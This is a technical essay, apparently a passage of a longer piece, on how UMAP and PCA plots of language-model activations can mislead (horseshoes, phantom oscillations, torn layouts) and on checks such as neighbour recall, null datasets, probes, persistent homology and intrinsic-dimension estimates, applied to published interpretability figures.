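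The researchers compared five ways of deciding which features belong to the same curve. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not recover the groups. Two measures based on which features are active together did much better. The comparison covered only three features for each of three concepts, but the failure of cosine similarity makes sense because features on the same curve, such as those for freezing and boiling, can point in quite different directions.

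This is a problem for UMAP plots of SAE features that use cosine distance, because UMAP then builds its neighbour graph from the measure that failed in this comparison. Features that jointly represent one curve may therefore end up scattered across the plot. A search for curves is more likely to succeed if each point is an activation, or if the features are first grouped by when they are active.

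Bhalla and colleagues describe the term "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope, because nobody has established that these curved structures meet the strict mathematical definition.

### Horseshoes in PCA

PCA can't bend a straight line, so it is an obvious check on a curve found with UMAP. If a curve also appears in a PCA plot, the points don't lie on a straight line in the full space. But the bend doesn't necessarily represent a second variable.

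In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008), Diaconis, Goel and Holmes analysed votes by 401 members of the 2005 US House of Representatives on 669 questions. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed and converted each disagreement rate d to 1 − exp(−d), which compresses large differences. A 3D plot made with multidimensional scaling showed two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA on the votes themselves gave a similar picture.

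Their explanation requires only a left–right ordering. Suppose the members are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and each bill divides them at a random point. The chance that two members disagree equals the distance between them. After compression, two members 0.01 apart are still about 0.01 apart, but the members at the ends are only 0.63 apart instead of 1. A hundred steps of that size add up to almost 1, so the line has to bend to bring its ends closer.

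PCA produces a horseshoe without any such compression because the votes themselves form a bent path. Along the path from the leftmost member to the rightmost, one vote flips at each bill's dividing point. Each flip is a step along a new coordinate, at right angles to all the earlier steps, so by Pythagoras' theorem the path is only 10 step-lengths from its start after 100 steps.

Activations would form the same kind of path if, for example, each rise in temperature replaced a few active features with new ones. For a long path of equal perpendicular steps, the first three principal components follow cos πt, cos 2πt and cos 3πt, and account for about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. The first component orders the temperatures from cold to hot. The second separates extreme cold and extreme heat from mild temperatures, so a researcher might label it "severity". But the model would have no separate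 variable for severity, because temperature alone determines the shape.

Researchers have seen this pattern in many fields. Diaconis and colleagues cite ecological surveys in which the underlying variable was altitude or distance from a lake, and psychologists call the pattern the Guttman effect. It may also occur in language models. Engels and colleagues mention that Hanna and colleagues found a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 in GPT-2, but the arrangement turned out to have no causal role.

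The order of points along a horseshoe can be real, but the second variable that a reader infers from the shape is an artefact. The order may also be unreliable near the tips. In the voting data, the most extreme members were slightly inward from the ends of the curves.

### Oscillations from smooth signals

PCA can also produce waves from data that contain none. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's paper on these "phantom oscillations", which arise when PCA is applied to signals that are smooth or shifted in time.

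*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how a shift does this. Suppose many neurons all respond with the same bell-shaped pulse z(t), but each has its own small delay or advance τᵢ. To a good approximation,

z(t + τᵢ) ≈ z(t) + τᵢ·z′(t).

The neurons' responses are therefore mixtures of the pulse and its slope z′(t), which is positive while the pulse rises and negative while it falls. The first PCA component looks like the pulse and the second looks like the slope. Plotted against each other, the two components form a curve, although every neuron carries the same signal. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, simulated neurons with random delays produced a horseshoe in this way.

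Real recordings can show such curves for similarly uninteresting reasons. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation* re-examined neural recordings by Churchland and colleagues, in which the principal components appeared to rotate together. The paper shuffled the experimental conditions separately for each neuron and the rotation remained, so it did not depend on coordination between the neurons' responses to particular conditions.

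For language models, the risk is greatest when points have a natural sequence, such as positions in a text or successive layers. *The purposeful drunkard* considers plots that follow activations from layer to layer. If the activations follow a random walk, their path shows no pattern in how the layers process the data. But the steps of a random walk in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so PCA turns it into the same smooth cosine curves as the voting model. A smooth arc across the layers could therefore come from random steps.

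Traces of earlier context can also produce a circle. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text with a hidden variable that moves between eight states on a ring. The average activations for the eight states formed a circle in PCA. However, the activations could still contain information about the previous state, which would make the averages for neighbouring states more alike. When the researchers used only the part of each document before the first change of state, the circle disappeared from the first two components. They argue that a ring may still exist on other components, since the hidden variable has only a small effect on the text.

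Vector length can also dominate a PCA plot. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language*, the first component at layer 12 explained 92.2% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.99995 with vector length. Rescaling all vectors to length one reduced the first component's share of the variance to 26.1%.

### When UMAP and PCA agree

A shape that appears in both UMAP and PCA is weaker evidence of real structure than it might seem. For a simple ordered sequence, UMAP's spectral initialization and the principal components can follow the same cosine waves, so both plots can show a horseshoe. Both methods also use the same activations, so both will reproduce any effect of prompt choice or leftover context.

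Some of the circles that PCA finds come from patterns in ordinary text. *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* explains that if how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the main patterns in those statistics are sine and cosine waves, and PCA arranges the months in a circle. The circle is really present in the activations, but it is weak evidence that the model does anything special with the calendar. The experiments by Engels and colleagues are much stronger evidence of that.

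Years don't repeat, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) predicts that they form an open loop whose components oscillate over time. The circle of twentieth-century years in GPT-2 may therefore be an open curve projected onto two of its axes. If so, the circle doesn't show that GPT-2 represents 1999 as close to 1900.

A UMAP plot without a circle does not rule out a circular arrangement in the activations. *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* compares PCA with diffusion maps, which derive coordinates from a neighbour graph much as UMAP's spectral initialisation does. In Gemma 2 2B, PCA showed the circle of months at layer 4, but diffusion maps showed it only at later layers and less evenly. The paper's proposed explanation is that PCA needs only the broad arrangement of the months to be circular, while a neighbour graph needs each month's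 activations to lie closest to those of adjacent months.

### A map of six emotions

Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* uses UMAP to compare emotions in Llama 3.1 8B with human judgements. One plot places six basic emotions (surprise, disgust, anger, happiness, sadness and fear) by human ratings of valence (how positive) and arousal (how energetic). A UMAP beside it shows one average position for each emotion, based on activations from short stories. Goodfire concludes that the model's representations mirror the human arrangement.

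The match is suggestive, but it rests on six points, and a reader can rotate or reflect the plot to improve the fit. Six points can go round a circle in only 60 orders, if rotations and reflections count as the same. A random arrangement would match the human order about once in 60 tries, and would loosely resemble it much more often.

A horseshoe could account for part of the resemblance. If the model ordered emotions mainly by valence, the second axis of a horseshoe would separate strongly positive and strongly negative emotions from mild ones, which could be mistaken for arousal. Comparing emotions with similar valence but different arousal, such as anger and sadness, would help distinguish the two explanations, but six emotions provide very few such pairs. Goodfire also cites two other studies that found a valence–arousal structure in language models, so the conclusion doesn't depend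 on this plot alone.

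## How to test the picture against the full activation space

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 activation vectors, half from legal texts and half from medical ones, and a 3D UMAP shows the two subjects as separate clusters. Some checks compare this plot with the full activation space, and others test for the separation without UMAP. The easiest check is to make the plot again.

### Repeating the run

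UMAP uses random numbers, so two runs with the same settings can give different layouts. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) ran UMAP twice at its default settings on 19,029 brain fibres, each described by 40 numbers and labelled with one of eight classes. One layout split a class into two parts with another class between them, while the other kept it whole.

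Islands that appear with some seeds but not others are unreliable. Islands that appear with every seed are only slightly more reliable, because default runs share nearly the same neighbour graph and starting positions. Using random starting positions instead can tangle a real shape, as it did with Kobak and Linderman's circle.

Rerunning UMAP with different settings is a harder test. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, tried UMAP on a Swiss roll, which is a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. None of their layouts recovered the flat sheet, and some values of n_neighbors split it into separate pieces.

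The researcher can also split the texts at random into two halves and run UMAP on each. This shows whether the islands depend on a few vectors. Testing the choice of texts requires texts from a different source, because if the collection has no malpractice cases, neither half will have any.

Trying five values of k, three of min_dist and four seeds produces 60 layouts. If each had a 5% chance of showing a striking pattern by accident, and the layouts were independent, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 95%. Layouts of the same data aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but choosing the clearest plot can still yield a pattern that isn't in the activations.

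People normally generate a range of projections, compare them side by side and select one, as *DumbleDR* (Morariu, Bibal and colleagues, 2021) describes. The paper notes that the inventors of t-SNE invited users to try various settings and keep the layout they preferred. Topos Institute raises the possibility of stacking the layouts for successive values of k and measuring how many consecutive values show the same grouping, but leaves open whether this would be any easier to justify. At a minimum, a paper can show all the layouts, or report how many of the 60 had the islands.

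### Neighbour recall

Neighbour recall measures how many of each point's nearest neighbours in the full space are still its neighbours in the plot. If Hᵢ is the set of the k nearest neighbours of point i in the activation space and Pᵢ is the set of its k nearest in the plot, then

recall = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Hᵢ ∩ Pᵢ| / k,

where n is the number of points and the vertical bars count the members that the two sets share.

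If the points in a plot were placed at random, the expected recall would be k/(n − 1), because each of a point's k neighbours in the plot would be equally likely to be any of the n − 1 other points, of which k are true neighbours. With k = 15, that is 0.0015 for 10,000 points and 0.088 for the 171 points of the emotion plot by Sofroniew and colleagues. A recall of 0.2 would therefore be more than 100 times the chance level for the larger dataset but little more than twice it for the smaller one.

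The researcher should take Hᵢ from the raw activations. Many people compress their data with PCA before running UMAP, and Chari and Pachter found that this step alone lost many of the original neighbours, particularly in larger datasets. Recall measured against the compressed data would not include that loss.

Average recall can also be high when the projection has torn a continuous shape. For example, UMAP drew the ring of 365 dates as a horseshoe, with a break between 14 and 15 August. At k = 14, each date's neighbours are the seven days on either side, and only 56 of the 5,110 entries in the neighbour lists cross the break. If the plot preserves all the others, its recall is 0.989, even though its shape is wrong. Colouring each point by its own recall would show the break, because the low values would all lie at the two tips of the horseshoe.

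Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit (2015), in *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts*, tested a more direct use of colour. When a viewer pointed at an item, the software coloured every point by its distance from that item in the original data. In the dates example, pointing at 14 August would light up 15 August at the opposite tip. Distant points that light up indicate a tear, and nearby points that stay dark are false neighbours. In their experiment, the colouring made people more reliable on local tasks, such as deciding whether a point was an outlier. They tested it on other projection methods, not UMAP, but it needs only the original distances and a plot.

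### Does low recall make a plot arbitrary?

UMAP plots often have low recall, and biologists have argued about how much that matters. Chari and Pachter studied single-cell data, in which each point is a cell and each coordinate is the activity of a gene. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after reduction to two dimensions, using the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all the cells in the two lists that appear in only one of them. The average distance was consistently above 0.7 for UMAP and t-SNE, which implies a recall below about 0.46.

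Picasso is a neural network that arranges cells into any outline the user chooses while trying to preserve the distances between them. It was built to show how little the shape of a UMAP or t-SNE plot means. When Picasso arranged three datasets into the outline of an elephant, it preserved the distances between cell types about as well as UMAP and t-SNE did, and it preserved the spread of cells within each type better.

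Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which UMAP and t-SNE don't try to preserve. They added four others:

- Neighbour accuracy is how often a cell's neighbours in the plot have the same cell type. It was over 90% for UMAP and t-SNE and under 62% for the elephant and for 2D PCA.
- Neighbour recall, at k = 10, was over 15% for UMAP and t-SNE and under 5% for the elephant and PCA. No method reached 40%.
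- The silhouette score of the cell types in the plot was more than 0.3 higher for UMAP and t-SNE.
- Adjusted mutual information, which measures how well clusters found in the plot match the cell types, was more than 0.25 higher.

The labels came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells whose true types they knew. UMAP and t-SNE again separated the types, while the elephant embedding and PCA did not.

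The two papers agree that UMAP loses most of a cell's exact neighbours. It usually replaces them with others from the same vicinity, so its neighbourhoods are not arbitrary, as Lause and colleagues show. But Chari and Pachter show that a plot can have an arbitrary outline and still preserve distances as well as UMAP does. Claims that a model arranges a concept as a curve or a sheet rely on the outline of a plot of its activations, and the reply by Lause and colleagues does not defend that use.

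Chari and Pachter also found cases where UMAP misrepresented how well two groups mix. They used two methods to merge two collections of pancreas cells. In the full space, both methods mixed the cells to a similar degree. In the UMAP plots, one method seemed to mix them well and the other to leave them apart.

The silhouette score was much higher in the UMAP plots than in the original data. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that distances in high dimensions are a poor guide to cell types, so a plot may be better if it doesn't preserve them. But UMAP also raised this score in simulations by Dalmaijer and colleagues, where it exaggerated weak separations, so the higher score may be an artefact.

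The remaining dispute is over whether these plots are useful for exploration. Chari and Pachter consider them counterproductive even for that, whereas Lause and colleagues recommend them for forming hypotheses. Both reject calculations based on the plot's coordinates, and Lause and colleagues want every finding from a plot confirmed in the original data.

### Errors of the graph and errors of the layout

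Low recall doesn't show whether UMAP lost the structure when it built the neighbour graph or when it laid the graph out. Van der Hoorn and colleagues distinguish the two by scoring the graph before UMAP lays it out. Their method needs labels for the groups that the researcher expects to see.

Their precision for a point is the total weight of its links to points with the same label, divided by the total weight of all its links. If legal vectors have a precision of 0.97, only 3% of their link weight goes to medical ones. Their recall is different from neighbour recall and asks whether the graph holds each group together:

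recall = T / (T + α·F₁ + (1 − α)·F₀).

For a given point, T is the number of other points with the same label that are linked directly to it. F₁ is the number of same-label points that aren't linked directly to it, and F₀ is the number that it can't reach even through a chain of points with that label. The user chooses α between 0 and 1. At α = 0, a group scores 1 if it forms a single connected piece.

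This explained why one class of brain fibres appeared in two parts. The class had very high recall at α = 0, so the graph connected all its members and the layout caused the split. Some of its points were also linked to the class lying between the two parts, so the two classes belonged close together. The unbroken layout had a higher silhouette score, but that score could not have shown that the broken layout contradicted the graph.

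The graph split another class into many pieces. The class's recall was near zero at the default of 15 neighbours, so rerunning the layout stage was unlikely to unite it. No single setting suited every class, since joining this one in t-SNE took a perplexity (t-SNE's counterpart to k) of about 1,331, and at 4,609 other classes moved much closer together.

At α = 0, a few stray vectors can make the recall score low. If 4,900 of the 5,000 legal vectors form one piece and the other 100 form a second, a vector in the large piece with 20 legal neighbours scores only 20/(20 + 100), or 0.17. The sizes of the pieces are therefore worth reporting too.

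Van der Hoorn and colleagues also use their scores to choose k, which makes sense when the plot is meant to show known groups. But if a researcher picks the k that best matches the labels, the match is no longer independent evidence that the activations are organised by those labels.

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, diagnose layouts without using labels. They add one new vector to a finished layout, hold all the other points still and find the position where the new point fits best. Repeating this for different vectors gives a map from the whole input space to the plot. Holding the other points still works only if adding one point barely moves them. With 5,000 points, deleting one changed the layouts they tested by 3–4%.

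The researcher can then move the new vector in small steps from the centre of the legal vectors to the centre of the medical ones. In PCA, its point on the plot would move steadily across. In t-SNE, which Liu and colleagues use as their main example, the point can jump from one cluster to the other. They tested this with 500 points from two overlapping groups. The layout pushed the points in the overlap to the edges of the clusters, so the groups looked more distinct than they were.

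They distinguish these jumps between large groups from fractures, which break a continuous region into small, arbitrary clusters. Their perturbation score measures how far a point moves in the plot after a moderate change to its vector, and high values indicate jumps. Their singularity score measures how sensitive the point's position is to a tiny change, and high values indicate fractures. t-SNE plots had more fractures when the perplexity was small.

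One of their tests used activations from ResNet-18, an image classifier. Some images were ambiguous between two categories, and the classifier's predictions for them were uncertain, but t-SNE placed them well inside one cluster. Many of these points had high perturbation scores. The same score might identify texts on the legal and medical islands that belong between the two.

### Null datasets

A null dataset is artificial data that lacks the structure in question. Running it through the same procedure shows what UMAP produces when that structure is absent.

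Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the activations is a natural choice. If the activations have mean **m**, principal components **v**₁, **v**₂, … and variances λ₁, λ₂, … along them, each null vector is

**m** + √λ₁·z₁·**v**₁ + √λ₂·z₂·**v**₂ + …,

where every z is a separate random draw from a standard normal distribution. The null cloud is as stretched as the real one, but it has no clusters, holes or bends. If its UMAP also forms a long curve, the curve in the real plot may reflect nothing more than one direction with a large variance.

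The other common null shuffles coordinates. The researcher randomly reassigns the 10,000 values of the first coordinate among the vectors, then does the same separately for each of the other 4,095 coordinates. Every coordinate keeps its own distribution, including any extreme values, but loses its relation to the others. This makes the null a weak test, because real activations would look different from it merely by having correlated coordinates, and so would random noise with correlated coordinates.

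If you shuffle the PCA coordinates instead, you roughly preserve the covariance, but you also preserve any gap that lies along a single component. If legal and medical vectors form two humps on the first component, the shuffled values still form two humps, and the null plot may show the same two islands. Islands in the null plot therefore don't prove that the original ones are artefacts.

To get a probability, the researcher chooses a statistic in advance, such as the range of thresholds over which DBSCAN finds two groups in the layout. If b out of m null datasets score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is

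(b + 1) / (m + 1).

With 99 null datasets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. Anyone who chose the real plot from 60 layouts needs to choose a plot for each null dataset from 60 layouts in the same way, or the comparison will favour the real data.

UMAP also has to fit each null dataset from scratch. When Chari and Pachter instead placed evenly distributed random points in an existing layout of cells, the points took on a structure like that of the cells.

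Showing that the activations differ from a null model rules out only that null model as an explanation. Islands caused by repeated instructions or omitted texts would easily pass a test against Gaussian vectors, because those vectors contain no exact duplicates and no gaps left by missing prompts.

### Looking for the gap without UMAP

A gap in the activation space should be detectable by clustering the vectors directly, but some clustering software is not fully independent of UMAP. Chari and Pachter point out that popular packages for single-cell data use the same neighbour graph for clustering and for UMAP, so an error in the graph will affect both results.

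Raising k shows whether a break in the graph disappears when each point has more neighbours. Dłotko, Gurnari and colleagues (2024) give two examples in *ClusterGraph*, each with 100 points. Points spread evenly over a square formed a disconnected graph at k = 2, and they recommend a larger k in such cases. The graph of points from two distant clumps was still disconnected at k = 20. A break that persists as k grows is better evidence of separate groups, though it can still come from missing prompts.

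Dłotko and colleagues then measure distances between clusters in the original space and write them on a diagram, so the layout can't distort them. Their options include the smallest and the average distance between members of two clusters. Any such distance needs a baseline for comparison. In pure noise with 4,096 dimensions, even a vector's nearest neighbour is about 88 away, so a distance of 88 between the closest legal and medical vectors is a gap only if nearest neighbours within each subject are much closer.

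*DRtool* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) provides a formal test based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the points with the least total length. If two groups are separate, few paths in the tree should cross from one to the other. The software counts these crossings and compares them with the counts from simulated data in which both groups belong to one cluster. The simulated points fill a box evenly, with a density based on the sparser group, which makes the test cautious.

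The test gave few false alarms. Lin and Fukuyama ran it 500 times on pairs of groups with no gap between them, in 5 to 100 dimensions, and it detected a gap twice. But it also misses real distinctions. In a sample of handwritten digits, it found 14 crossings between an island of fives and an island of eights, where a single cluster would have given about 12. It told the two digits apart only with a larger sample.

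The clearest example comes from immune cells. UMAP drew two islands whose cells had completely different levels of a marker called CD161. In a sample with 242 cells on the two islands, the test gave p = 0.87, which on its own would suggest no gap. Lin and Fukuyama then sampled 4,000 cells from the cluster that contained these islands and got p = 0.17. With 5,000 cells, p fell below 0.01.

A high p-value from this test is therefore weak evidence against a gap. The low p-value also needs care, because adding data until a test succeeds makes false positives more likely, though in this case the marker supports the result. Outlining two islands on a UMAP plot and then testing the same points carries a similar risk, since the outline may follow a region that is sparse by chance. It is safer to define the boundary with half the vectors and run the test on the other half.

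Lin and Fukuyama expect the test to lose power as the number of dimensions grows. So in an activation space, it could easily miss a distinction that lies along one direction, even if a linear probe would find it.

### Probes and Cover's theorem

In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can often find a flat boundary between the legal and medical vectors even if the labels are meaningless.

The mathematician Thomas Cover worked out how often in 1965. Suppose N points in d dimensions have no special alignment (no more than d of them lie on any flat surface of d − 1 dimensions), and each gets one of two labels by the toss of a coin. The probability that a flat boundary separates the labels perfectly is

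2^(1−N) · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The probability is 1 for up to d + 1 points and exactly one half for 2(d + 1) points:

| Dimensions | Random labels always separable up to | Separable half the time at |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 points | 8 points |
| 4,096 | 4,097 points | 8,194 points |

In 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can separate the two classes for about 98% of random labellings of 8,000 points, but for only about 1% of labellings of 8,400. In three dimensions, it can do so for about 0.2% of random labellings of 20 points.

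Perfect separation of a few thousand training vectors in the full space is therefore not evidence that they carry information about the label. If the same vectors also separated perfectly in a 3D plot, that would be strong evidence, because UMAP was fitted without the labels and random labels would almost never separate perfectly in three dimensions. The plot still wouldn't show how wide any gap between the classes is in the full space.

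The training data can show a large gap where none exists. With 4,097 or fewer vectors in general position, there is always a direction along which every legal vector has the value +1 and every medical vector has the value −1. A plot along this direction would show two tight spikes, even if the labels were random.

The remedy is to test the probe on vectors it did not see in training. A probe trained on random labels gets about 50% of new cases right. With 200 test vectors, that score has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so a result of 52% could easily be chance, but 65% is unlikely to be.

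Held-out accuracy can still mislead if the test texts resemble the training texts too closely. If all the prompts come from ten templates, the researcher should train the probe on some templates and test it on others. A second probe trained only on word counts or text length shows how much of the accuracy comes from superficial differences between legal and medical writing. Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds requires interventions on the activations.

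After measuring the probe's accuracy, the researcher can check for a gap by plotting the probe's scores on the held-out vectors. Two humps with few scores between them are evidence of a gap along the probe's direction. One broad hump means either that the label varies along a continuum, as in the evenly filled square, or that two groups overlap too much to tell apart. Two round groups of equal size show no dip between them until their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart.

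### Persistent homology for loops and hollow surfaces

Unlike clustering and probes, persistent homology tests for a ring or a sphere. It does this by looking for holes at every scale. In its most common form, it links every pair of points closer than a distance r, fills in every triangle the links form, and lets r grow from zero. A loop appears when links close up around an empty region, and disappears when triangles fill that region. Loops that last over a wide range of r are the most likely to be real.

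Suppose the average activation vectors for the twelve months lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring months are 0.52 apart, so the loop appears at r = 0.52. It disappears at r = 1.73, when triangles such as the one joining January, May and September reach across the middle. No other loop appears. This makes precise the earlier requirement that a ring have no shortcuts across it.

The same procedure with filled tetrahedra can detect enclosed voids. The counts identify some shapes but leave others indistinguishable:

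| Shape | Loops | Enclosed voids |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, flat sheet or open curve | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 2 | 1 |

Persistent homology can test a claim that months form a ring, but not a claim that temperatures form a curve or that colours form a sheet. For example, it gives the same result for a straight line and a horseshoe.

Noise is a serious problem in activation spaces. If the researcher uses one vector per month instead of an average, and each coordinate varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05 (a twentieth of the circle's radius), the noise across 4,096 dimensions adds about 20.5 to every squared distance. The loop now typically appears at a distance of about 4.55 and disappears at about 4.85, so it lasts for a far smaller share of the distance scale. Averaging many vectors or keeping only the leading PCA components reduces the noise, though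 the PCA approach would lose a loop outside those components. Gaussian null datasets can show how long loops last by chance.

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, use a different method, Mapper, to look for loops and branches. They divide the activation vectors into overlapping slices by length and run DBSCAN on each slice in the full space. Each cluster becomes a dot, and a line joins two dots if their clusters share vectors. For image classifiers and the language model BERT, the diagrams had branches and loops that correspond to changing patterns of activation, including a branch that separates deer from horses.

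Mapper avoids UMAP's layout, but the researcher must still choose the quantity used for sorting, the number and overlap of the slices, and two DBSCAN parameters. These choices can hide a loop completely. Some researchers, for example, rescale every activation vector to length one before plotting. Sorting those vectors by length puts them all in one slice, so Mapper shows a ring as a single dot.

### Intrinsic dimension

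Distinguishing a curve from a sheet or a ball requires an estimate of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data. Most estimates are based on how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. When the radius around a point doubles, the number of neighbours within it roughly doubles on a curve, quadruples on a sheet and grows eightfold in a solid ball.

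A popular estimator called TwoNN needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density is roughly constant over such short distances, the intrinsic dimension is about

D = n / Σᵢ ln(r₂ / r₁),

with the sum taken over all n points. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first on a curve, 1.41 times as far on a sheet and only 1.07 times as far in ten dimensions.

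TwoNN assumes that points are randomly distributed, but vectors collected from a set of prompts often aren't. If the researcher collects one vector for each degree from −50 °C to 50 °C and the vectors are evenly spaced along a curve, each vector's two nearest neighbours are equally far away. The logarithms are then close to zero, and the estimate grows towards infinity even though a curve has only one dimension. Duplicate vectors also break the formula, because r₁ is zero. In data with many dimensions, estimates tend to be too low unless the sample is enormous.

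The estimated dimension also depends on scale. A long, narrow band looks two-dimensional at short distances and one-dimensional at long ones, and noise around a curve can make it look high-dimensional at the shortest distances. Repeating the estimate on random subsamples of different sizes shows how it changes with scale, because points in smaller subsamples are farther apart. If the estimate stays near 2 over a wide range of spacings while the 3D plot shows a thin curve, UMAP has probably squeezed a band into a curve, as it did with the flat ring that Damrich and Hamprecht tested.

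## Published UMAP pictures of language models under these tests

### Attention and MLP outputs

Ning and colleagues found that attention and MLP outputs occupy separate regions in both PCA and 2D UMAP plots of GPT-2 and LLaMa, across many of the middle blocks.

The PCA plots show vectors averaged over all the texts, 128 for GPT-2 and 64 for LLaMa. Averaging can make groups look much more separate than they are. For example, if attention and MLP outputs each have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction and their centres are 0.5 apart, assigning each vector to the nearer centre would be right only about 60% of the time. After averaging over 128 independent texts, the standard deviation falls to about 0.09, so the centres are more than five standard deviations apart. The PCA plots therefore show that the averages differ, but not how well the individual outputs separate.

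The UMAP plots show individual outputs that were not used to fit the layout. UMAP places a new point near its nearest neighbours among the fitted points, so if new attention outputs land in the attention region, most of their neighbours are attention outputs too. This is an informal test on held-out data. It would be stronger if the result were given as a percentage and the new vectors came from different texts.

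Part of the separation in GPT-2 could come from constant vectors. Each component adds its own constant vector to its output, the same for every token, and these constants alone could separate the groups. LLaMa has no such constants, but its outputs also separate, so the constants can't be the whole explanation.

The paper's finding that attention and MLP outputs differ probably holds, but the size of the gap in the UMAP plot does not measure how far apart they are. A linear probe trained on some blocks and tested on others would show whether one boundary separates the two throughout the model. It is also unclear which layers the plots cover, because the paper names GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, but numbers the blocks from 0 to 11, as in the smallest GPT-2.

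To examine the shapes formed by token position, Ning and colleagues reduced the vectors to six principal components and plotted all 15 pairs. GPT-2's positions formed a wavy curve in every pair, which they describe as a kind of helix. PCA turns many smooth sequences into waves, so the plots alone don't establish a helix. However, two earlier analyses of GPT-2's position vectors also describe one. In LLaMa, the early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud, visible only on the earlier components. Ning and colleagues leave open whether this comes from the way LLaMa encodes position or from attention outputs becoming more alike as the text gets longer.

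### Ages, diseases and a collapse

*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) used 2D UMAPs to study how five language models represent medical information. One set of prompts described patients aged 1 to 100. At layer 37 of Llama 3.3 70B, the points for "she" prompts had a break between ages 17 and 18, and the points for "he" and "someone" prompts had a similar break.

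A break between 17 and 18, the usual age of adulthood, is plausible, and UMAP would be unlikely to tear three separate layouts at the same age by chance. But Marinescu and colleagues chose to highlight layer 37, out of many layers, because the break is largest there. The decisive check is whether the activation vectors for 17 and 18 are further apart than those for other consecutive ages. The paper measures how well age follows a straight line using the 2D UMAP coordinates, so a tear in the layout would affect that measure too.

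The paper scores clusters of symptoms, diseases and drugs in a 30-dimensional UMAP, to keep more information than two dimensions allow. Even in 30 dimensions, UMAP can still exaggerate separation or break up continuous data. These distortions matter most when comparing layers, because each layer has its own layout. They matter less for the finding that drugs cluster better by medical specialty than by how they work, because both sets of labels apply to the same points.

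Marinescu and colleagues also describe disease progression as circular in Llama, because late-stage prompts come back towards early-stage ones. In Parkinson's disease, for example, some late stages were closer to the healthy first stage than stages 3 and 4 were.

A 2D UMAP can make late stages appear to return towards the first even when the stages lie along a straight line. UMAP starts by arranging an evenly spaced chain in a horseshoe. If each coordinate runs from −1 to 1, the two ends are 2.00 apart and each is 2.24 from the middle, so the last stage would start closer to the first than the middle stage does. In 3D, the added coordinate puts the ends 2.83 apart and the middle 2.45 from each, so the apparent return disappears. UMAP then moves the points, so the finished plots could differ. Distances between the original activation vectors would show whether late stages really return towards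 the first.

In Gemma 3 27B, the points collapse at some middle layers, such as layer 20, and spread out again later. UMAP ignores the overall scale of the activations, so the collapse must reflect a change in which vectors are neighbours, perhaps because a few coordinates with very large values dominate the distances. It does not show that the activations became more alike. Later layers compute only from layer 20's output, so the information that reappears must still be present in layer 20's activations.

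### A serpent made of susceptibilities

*Embryology of a Language Model* has an unusually thorough set of checks. It studies a small model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers. Each point in its UMAP is a token in its context, described by 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one for each head. In simplified form, the susceptibility of head C for a token y that follows a context x is

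χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where the covariance is over small random changes to the model's weights. Here φ is the change in the model's average loss when only the weights of head C vary, ℓ is the loss on token y, and L is the average loss. If changes to a head that make the model worse overall also make y less likely, χ is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict y. A positive value suggests that the head works against y.

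Two tokens can therefore be close in this plot because the same heads help predict them, even if their activation vectors are far apart.

The paper plots 260,000 tokens with k = 45. The layout has three coordinates, which the paper shows as flat views from different sides. The points form a long, thin body with coloured bands for different types of token, which the paper nicknames the rainbow serpent. PCA on the same 16 numbers confirms some of its parts more clearly than others:

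| Part of the plot | Where it appears in PCA | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the body | First component | 95.2% |
| Repeated phrases on one side, word endings on the other | Second component | 2.6% |
| Streak of numbers | Fifth component | 0.3% |
| "Fin" of spaces | Not visible in the first three components | – |

The length is real, since the first principal component has about 36 times the variance of the second, which makes the original cloud about six times as long as it is wide. This is not very surprising, because Gaussian noise with the same covariance would be just as elongated. The first component mainly reflects a token's average susceptibility across the heads.

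The paper's best-supported claim concerns induction, the ability to continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. After "the cat" has appeared once, for example, an induction circuit helps the model predict "cat" after the next "the". The serpent becomes thicker between training steps 9,000 and 17,500, when this circuit develops. Over the same period, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens, which doesn't depend on UMAP, rises from 2.3% to 6.4%.

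The fin consists of spaces that follow other spaces, and those nearer its edge have more spaces before them. In a PCA plot of the first three components, these tokens form a dense cluster inside the body. The paper concludes that the information separating the fin lies in the remaining components, which hold 1.6% of the variance. UMAP may also have enlarged the cluster, because it evens out density. The fin's size therefore doesn't reliably show how much these tokens differ from others. The ordering by number of preceding spaces is better supported, because the paper also plots the heads' average susceptibilities for different numbers of preceding spaces.

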